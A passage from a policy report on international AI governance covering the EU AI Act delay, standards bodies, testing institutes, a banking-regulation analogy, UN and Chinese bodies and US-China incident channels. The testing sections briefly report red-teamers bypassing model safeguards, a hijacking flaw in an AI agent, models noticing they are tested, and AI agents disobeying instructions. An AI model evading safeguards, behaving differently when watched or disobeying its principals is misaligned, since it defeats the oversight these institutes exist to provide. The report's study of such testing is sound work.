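| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation delayed some of the AI Act's rules, but not its separate rules for general-purpose models. It also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

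The best argument for the delay is that without it, companies might have paid for compliance twice, first based on a guess at what the law required and again when the standards appeared. Small companies depend more on standards because they are less able than large ones to afford lawyers to interpret the law. National authorities were not ready either, so a company with a question might have had nobody to ask.

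The delay leaves people judged by these systems, such as job applicants rejected by faulty software, without the act's promised protections for 16 more months. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and suggested keeping the original date for some duties.

The delay can also have permanent effects. If a company puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Companies now have 16 more months to launch products that are exempt in this way, and a reason to avoid redesigning them later. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

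Many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that gain time when the standards are late, which gives those companies an incentive to delay. Nobody has shown that anyone stalled on purpose, but rewarding lateness sets a poor precedent. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are missing, and these also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission could have used that power for the most urgent areas.

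A delay was reasonable for technical requirements such as accuracy and cybersecurity, because companies needed the detail in the standards. It was harder to justify for requirements to keep logs or give customers clear instructions, which a careful company can meet without a European standard. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards slip again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

### NIST and the UN telecommunication agency

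A single agency can write guidance faster than an international committee. NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about a year before the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Under the framework's four functions, a company first assigns responsibility (govern), then works out how a system could do harm (map), measures the risks (measure) and decides what to do about them (manage).

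The framework is voluntary, but laws can build on it. The Texas defence names NIST's guidance on generative AI, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards.

But an agency's guidance can change with the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the framework. ISO's slow voting offers some protection against such changes. NIST has been trying to combine the two methods by writing early "zero drafts" for standards committees to develop. Starting with a full text can save a committee months, although whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the result.

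China has been active at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Its members are states, so governments have more direct control there than at ISO, and developing countries often adopt its recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that an ITU study group is working on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In July 2026, at the ITU's AI summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative for organisations around the world to pool their tests and expertise.

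Pooled tests would help countries that cannot afford to write their own. But developers can train models on questions that many organisations share, which makes the scores misleading. The countries that supply most of the questions also decide which dangers the tests cover. China's own approval tests mainly cover political and social content, so a health ministry in Kenya might learn little about cyberattacks from a pool built from them.

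### Government testing institutes

None of the major standards that Portail Qualité lists contains a test of whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack or sabotage its developer's work. Government institutes have had to create such tests themselves.

Britain set up the first government institute for testing AI, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It tests models before and after release, usually with the developer's consent, because it has no legal power to demand access. In 2024 it published Inspect, free software for running tests, which other institutes and companies also use.

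The institute summarised two years of work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was getting harder. They needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

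Both sides of the argument over regulation can use that last comparison, because developers can clearly improve their safeguards when they try, but no safeguard had yet stopped a skilled attacker.

The two leading institutes, in Britain and the United States, dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, days after both countries declined to sign a summit statement in Paris. The American one became CAISI in June. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) presents the changes as part of a wider turn towards national security and winning the AI race. The British institute nevertheless continued to study loss of control under its new name.

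CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also cover models after release, and the companies benefit when testing finds security flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way to hijack the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

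These agreements work well when a company wants to know about a problem and can fix it cheaply. They offer much less protection when a finding would delay an important launch, because the company can ignore the advice or stop cooperating.

Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have also created or announced institutes. Singapore's is based at a university, and India's coordinates work at several research centres. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It links existing Chinese research bodies and has no large central laboratory.

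### The international network and its joint tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States; China was not a member.

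In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes a narrower aim of agreeing on how to measure AI systems. That aim suits governments that put innovation first. The White House's 2025 action plan, for example, called for better evaluations, partly because businesses hesitate to buy AI they cannot trust.

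The members have tested models together several times, sometimes in pairs and sometimes as a network.

| Date | Testers | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US and UK institutes | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with known methods |
| November 2024 | Network pilot | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Small differences in method changed the scores |
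| December 2024 | US and UK institutes | OpenAI's o1 | It solved 45 percent of a set of cyber challenges, against 35 percent for the best earlier model tested |
| Published June 2025 | Network | Two models in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Network | AI agents, for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Automated graders missed some failures that people noticed |

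The models in these tests are now old, but the lessons about method still matter. If two institutes run the same test with different instructions, time limits or numbers of attempts, they may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. For example, if a model succeeds at an attack in 10 percent of attempts, an institute that allows one attempt will usually see it fail, while one that allows 20 has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Governments cannot base a common rule on such tests until they agree on these details.

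The language results show why a network is useful. A tester who speaks Swahili or Telugu can discover in an afternoon that a safeguard fails in that language, which an American laboratory might never notice.

Tests before release also miss problems that appear only in use. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally wanted more data from real deployments and independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. When the British institute examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output often stated that it was probably being tested.

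### The Basel Committee and its 8 percent rule

An informal network of bank regulators has come to set rules for most of the world. On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had already paid it in German marks that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York. At the end of the year, the central bank governors of ten leading economies and their partners created what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It had no treaty, and its decisions have never had legal force.

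Its members faced a dilemma much like the one over AI. In the 1980s, after several Latin American countries could not pay their debts, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, the money a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. More capital makes a bank safer but usually lowers its owners' return. The banks complained that Japanese rivals with less capital would take their business.

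In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard for banks and indicated that foreign banks in their markets might have to meet it. New York and London were the world's main financial centres, so Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee had a strong reason to negotiate. In July 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk.

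| Asset worth $100 million | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Bonds of governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 0% | None |

More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule, although most had no part in writing it. Their banks wanted to borrow and open branches abroad, and foreign regulators and investors trusted banks that met it.

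The weights were so crude that a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a failing one, which gave banks a reason to make riskier loans. The committee responded by letting banks calculate risk with their own models. It allowed this for trading risks from 1996, and for large banks' loans under the Basel II agreement of 2004.

A bank that estimated lower risks could now hold less capital. In June 2007 Britain's regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender. The average risk weight on its home loans fell from about 50 percent to about 15 percent, which cut the capital it needed for $100 million of mortgages from $4 million to $1.2 million. The bank announced that it would raise its dividend by about 30 percent. Less than two months later, depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock failed mainly because it could no longer borrow from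 other lenders, but the approval had encouraged it to pay out money just before it needed more.

In 2013 the committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio from 10 percent to as low as 8 or as high as 12. The committee later set a floor, so a bank that uses its own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives.

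AI developers also assess the risks of their own products and benefit from low estimates. Under a similar floor, they could use their own tests but would have to take at least the precautions indicated by the results of a common government test. The testing network is still far from such a rule. Most AI institutes cannot impose anything, whereas the Basel Committee's members could impose capital rules at home. The committee could also start from balance sheets, which accountants had been measuring for centuries, while the institutes are still working out how many attempts to give a model at each test task.

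Access to major markets could push AI developers to meet common standards, as access to New York and London did for banks. If the United States and the EU accepted the same test, most developers would want to pass it. But governments would still be tempted to delay applying standards they had agreed to. The EU postponed part of its newest bank rules in 2024 and again in 2025 because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks feared losing business.

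## United Nations bodies, summits and rival international organisations

The Basel Committee began with a few rich countries and wrote a rule that more than 100 others later adopted. The United Nations has instead invited all 193 member states to talk about AI before anyone has proposed a rule. There are also summits, a Chinese-led organisation and an American-led coalition. Scholars call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a regime complex.

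### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration saying that the most advanced models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration created no duties, but governments began to set up testing institutes. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, which reached its second edition in February 2026. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's SB 53 later made much the same promise a legal duty.

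After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that many attendees found it closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. At the February 2026 summit in Delhi, India emphasised AI's impact and sharing its benefits among nations.

Each host of the AI summits picks the theme, and the series has no permanent staff to follow up earlier promises. France could therefore turn a safety summit into a showcase for investment without anyone's approval. The change also reflected which countries attended, because a country with no frontier developer usually has more to ask about access to AI than about catastrophic risk.

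### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments can discuss it. The panel's 40 members do not represent their governments. Two are American and two work in China. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

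The panel published its first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they already don't. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and the institutions that could do it for them are still "embryonic". The report reflects broad agreement among the panel's members, though no member has to endorse every point.

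The panel left policy advice to others. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a forum that does not negotiate. It meets for two days a year alongside an existing summit and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, while the panel's mandate runs for three years.

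Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and data) first. Most other groups, including companies and civil society, ranked safety first.

The two priorities overlap, since a ministry without engineers cannot check whether a model is safe. But they lead to different institutions. A government that needs a donor for training and computing power has little reason to offend potential donor countries by demanding limits on their companies. According to figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite, more than 150 countries have no major AI computing centre, and these countries form the majority in a body where each state has one vote.

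### Wide membership or demanding rules

An institution can usually have many members or strict rules, but not both. Suppose ten countries are negotiating a safety rule whose strictness can range from 1 to 10. The most reluctant country will accept no more than 1, the next no more than 2, and so on up to the keenest, which will accept 10. If all ten must agree, the rule can be no stricter than 1. If the five keenest make their own agreement, they can set it at 6.

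Multiplying the number of members by the strictness gives a rough total effect of 10 for the universal rule and 30 for the smaller club. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called the universal rule's result the "law of the least ambitious programme". Chatham House, a British research institute, similarly criticises the UN because seeking consensus can weaken a text until nobody objects. Even the much smaller group that negotiated the Council of Europe's binding AI convention had to make trade-offs to reach consensus, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank.

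However, the club has a serious weakness for frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If the United States and China are the most reluctant countries, the five keenest will have a strict rule but almost no frontier developers to apply it to.

Countries keen on an agreement can get round this problem by offering reluctant ones something they want, such as the market access that helped the Basel rules spread. Alternatively, all countries can sign a weak agreement and strengthen it later. Chesterman points out that human rights law developed in this way, with commitments that were broad but shallow at first. This approach may be too slow for AI, whose developers now release new models every few months. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 but did not adopt the two binding covenants based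 on it until 1966, and those took another ten years to come into force.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose wide membership for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

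Eight more countries soon joined. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 16 members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any G7 country. In November, China's state news agency, Xinhua, put the number of founding members at 38.

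Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is meant to help members build AI skills, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and align national strategies and technical standards. It also aims to address AI's risks, but only for civilian uses, and nothing Magliveras describes obliges a member to test or restrain a model. He thinks WAICO could later issue binding principles without another treaty.

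A Council of all the members makes decisions. It first seeks consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could pass a decision.

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Xinhua reported, before any other signatory. Magliveras worries that an organisation with only three members could take decisions on a single vote. It would need at least two votes, because two members must attend and decisions require a two-thirds majority. But he is right that such a small body would hardly be a world organisation.

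Members will pay dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, under which poor countries pay less. WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if its Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's work. A Chinese developer could therefore fund courses that train officials to use its own models. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will encourage a real variety of approaches or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

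Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as being for show, with no clear commitments and few African members. They were wrong about African membership, since ten of the first 29 signatories were African, but their complaint about commitments is fairer. Participants also suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Programmers in Kenya, for example, can download these models whether or not their country belongs to any international organisation.

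### Pax Silica

The United States has chosen a smaller group with a narrower purpose, the supply-chain group Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

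Older Western groups define themselves by democracy and human rights, but Chatham House observes that Pax Silica is based on "shared interests" in supply chains and economic advantage. A country can therefore join without meeting any political conditions, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

Pax Silica has little money so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The plan is to start with a system that speeds chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Tanner and colleagues heard several participants ask what the group had to offer without a public plan. Many signatories also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, because the export controls on Fable 5 had cut off allies too.

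The members nevertheless control some of the most important inputs to AI. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. For now these governments use the group to speed up supply, but if they wanted to make safety a condition of buying chips, they would have far more leverage than the Global Dialogue has.

### A score for fifteen institutions

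Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how these bodies differ. In June 2026, shortly before the signing in Shanghai, they compared 15 international institutions, agreements and laws. They gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much it emphasised each of several principles, and combined five of the marks into an index:

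orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act scored −2, which requires no marks for the first three principles and full marks for the other two: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2. WAICO scored +2, which it could have reached with full marks for the first three and half marks for the other two: (1 + 1 + 1) − (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. Full marks for sovereignty and development and none for the other principles would also give +2. The paper prints only the totals, so readers cannot tell whether WAICO gives safety any weight.

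The study also rated each body's openness from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal membership). It gave a body one point for each of five formal features it had: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
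| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All eight Western and like-minded bodies scored below zero. Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing organisation was both open to every state and focused on development, and that WAICO would fill this gap. The only other entry they placed in that category was a 2023 Chinese declaration that led to WAICO.

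That conclusion depends on a small difference in scores. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is also open to every state, and its recommendation scored +1. It falls outside the supposedly empty space only because the boundary lies somewhere between +1 and the +1.5 given to China's declaration, so a half-point change in one judgement could have moved it inside. Nobody outside the team checked the scores, and the paper lists formal tests of agreement between coders as a next step. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper also excludes the International Telecommunication Union as a technical agency, although it has near-universal membership and a mission to close the digital divide.

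The subtraction is a deeper problem because it treats development and safety as opposites. An institution that cared a great deal about everything would score +1, and so would one that cared only about sovereignty. The UN's score of zero could mean that it gives both aims equal weight or that it cares little about either. Separate scores would have shown that a body can pursue both aims, as a programme that trained Kenyan officials to test models would.

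The study predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political test for members and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by rich democracies. All three predictions have held up so far. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both groups, but most of WAICO's members do not. The study's low mark for machinery is already out of date, since the July agreement provides for all five items.

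### One central body or many

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020) whether one organisation should govern AI worldwide. A central body would avoid duplicated work and conflicting rules. Poor countries could follow one negotiation instead of dozens, and a government that disliked a rule could not turn to a more favourable forum. But a central body would be slow to create and hard to reform, and a bad design could last for decades. With many bodies, some can experiment and others can copy what works.

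In practice, governments have spread AI governance across many initiatives. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 worldwide in November 2025, while 118 countries took part in none of the main international ones. They want the Global Dialogue to combine these efforts in a single "roadmap" with annexes on testing, access to computing power and other subjects. The Dialogue would need a mandate to negotiate before it could do this.

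In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) thinks that spreading AI governance across many organisations matters less than it seems. His team at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20, and found that these bodies increasingly agree on aims but differ on methods. On transparency, for example, APEC stresses human officials who authorise decisions, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN stresses telling people when AI affects them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov argues that governments could accept each other's methods as equivalent, as countries can with driving licences even when their tests differ.

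However, organisations that state their aims in the same words often mean different things by them, as Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found when they compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. Turbov also expects the bodies to complement each other, with NATO handling security and the OECD writing standards. But Guey and colleagues cite a survey by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg that found little division of labour among more than 100 institutions. If that is right, many of the 2,220 initiatives are doing the same work, and possibly none is testing the most important models.

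In his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas gives governments ways to judge whether a set of institutions is effective, coherent and able to survive changes in the technology, rather than a blueprint. He is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because most also have harmless uses, and prefers to focus on what systems can do.

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who helped draft the UN advisory report that led to the panel, admires the book but objects to its use of "we". Maas uses the word more than 400 times, mostly to say what "we" should do, without explaining why the people who hold power over AI would do it. Companies decide what to build and when to release it. States control markets and chips, but they have different interests. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to respecting human rights law in their own digital legislation, but only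 called on technology companies to do the same.

The export controls on Anthropic support Chesterman's objection, because no international body could have imposed them. A proposed institution therefore needs at least one member that controls chips, a large market or the developers, and has a reason to use that power. The Basel Committee met both conditions. Pax Silica has such members but does not aim at safety, and the Global Dialogue lacks both the power and the mandate.

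Chesterman and Chatham House both suspect that only a crisis will give states a reason to build international institutions to govern AI. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second.

### When the United States leaves

The Trump administration has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in January 2026 it ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies and agreements. It still takes part in some AI diplomacy, including through the G7, APEC and the network of testing institutes, and a White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. But in September 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

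The World Health Organization cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, partly because the United States left. AI bodies have small budgets, so they would lose less money if the United States left them, but they would also lose access to most of the world's frontier developers and many of the people who understand their models.

A country that leaves a UN body also gives up its influence over that body's rules. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, and UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 without it. When the Biden administration rejoined in 2023, it argued that staying away had helped China shape standards for new technology. The recommendation was hardly a victory for China, because it opposes mass surveillance and the scoring of citizens by their behaviour. But China could accept it without giving up much, because it has no means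 of enforcement. The United States is due to leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026.

In the example of the ten countries, the other nine could agree on a rule twice as strict if the most reluctant one left. A member's exit can therefore make stricter rules possible. The Paris agreement survived the first American withdrawal, in 2020, and no other country left. If the United States left an AI institution, the remaining members would still have to regulate American companies through their own markets, as the EU does with its AI Act.

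Chatham House notes that China is strengthening its parallel institutions. A developing country that wants help with AI can now turn to a Chinese organisation or to a UN process with almost no budget. The participants Tanner and colleagues heard from agreed that American involvement would make any forum more likely to succeed.

### What the climate panel could and could not move

The UN's AI panel follows the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Each IPCC assessment takes five to seven years and relies on hundreds of scientists who volunteer to assess published research. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This is slow and lets any government soften the wording, but it also makes the findings hard for governments to dismiss later.

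The IPCC changed what governments argued about. Its first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention two years later. In 2018 it reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would mean reaching net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. Britain wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law the next year, and most large economies soon announced similar goals. Officials, investors and campaigners could then measure policies against a shared target.

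Shared science did not settle how countries should divide the burden of cutting emissions. In July 1997, less than two years after the IPCC had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Better measurements of the atmosphere could not resolve the senators' objection to being bound alone. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2024.

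Powerful members have also put pressure on the IPCC itself. In 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether it could have the IPCC's chairman, Robert Watson, replaced. He lost his post the following year after the US government backed another candidate. In December 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from "welcoming" the 1.5°C report. The IPCC was also among the 66 bodies on the January 2026 list, though other organisations can still nominate American scientists to work on its reports.

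The AI panel's members control their own text, so no government can delete a sentence, and they can publish every year. But because no government has approved the findings, delegates who dislike them can ignore them more easily. The panel also depends on companies for much of its evidence. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but outsiders need a developer's permission to study how a model behaves inside its laboratory.

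Before the Dialogue meets in New York, the panel plans to publish short reports on particular subjects, including how well existing AI rules work. The report on existing rules could be unusually useful to governments that put innovation first. Many of them say that safety rules do more harm than good, and the panel could examine that claim without recommending any policy.

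## Crisis channels and limited understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China have most of the world's frontier developers, so even a modest agreement between them could do more about AI accidents than a resolution backed by a hundred other countries. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though neither agreed to limit its own developers. Such a warning is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these plans would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and that they include no means of enforcement. Governments that put innovation first can accept them for those reasons.

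### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026).

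In September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China's vice premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept the dispute over chip exports out of that discussion. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Trump posted that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep it under human control.

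Each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match closely except in one term. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House used "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text used "AI". The difference is probably only in name, but officials who have to decide whether an event is an "SI incident" will need a common definition.

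| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What existed by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "SI Dialogue", to meet again by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November | A session during September's trade talks |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | An agreement to create one |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not in the public summary | A stated aim |
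| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting | Bessent's description |
| Military crisis communication | "Practical" measures under discussion | A memorandum to sign "as soon as possible" | Talks between officers |

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Trump told the APEC meeting that he opposed robust regulation. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

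### Humans in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's report does not mention this, so outsiders have only the US account. Governments often leave things out of such reports, so the omission does not show that China disagrees.

That description is also loose. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule for every decision would affect the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, because a sailor may have only seconds to react, but a rule for major operations would not. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target,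 or only that a general ordered the operation.

An earlier understanding was narrower and clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was easy to agree to, since no leader wants to give up that decision. It also did not stop either country from using AI to detect missile launches or advise its leaders, so a president could order a nuclear strike because of an AI system's false alarm without breaching its wording.

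The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons, and some of them would lose much of their value if a human had to approve every shot, so each military has a stronger reason to interpret the understanding narrowly. A short joint text defining "major" and "involved" would make the understanding much more useful, even without inspections.

### Who would answer the line?

By 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would call for a message or how the receiver should respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had also not announced a date for the November dialogue, though Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*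 (2026).

The military talks are more established. The two armed forces' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the officers discussed additional channels. Later that month, the two militaries reviewed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Both forums predate the 2026 summits, and neither account of them mentions AI.

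Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) announced the crisis memorandum in September, but the two countries were still negotiating it in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, attributed the slow progress to disagreements inside the US administration.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. The obvious American agency for this work is CAISI, which is short of money and has no permanent head.

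The choice of lead agency also matters. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in an earlier round of AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury took over, and China's commerce ministry placed the September session within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He meet often, which helps. But a tariff dispute could now also interrupt the AI talks, much as China suspended climate talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

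### How a warning would work

An incident channel needs a trigger that both sides understand in advance. For example, each government could send a message whenever an AI system from its country has entered computers in the other without permission, or might soon do so. If the threshold is too low, the receiver will get dozens of trivial messages and stop reading them closely. If it is too high, officials will argue about whether an incident qualifies while the damage spreads. In an article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

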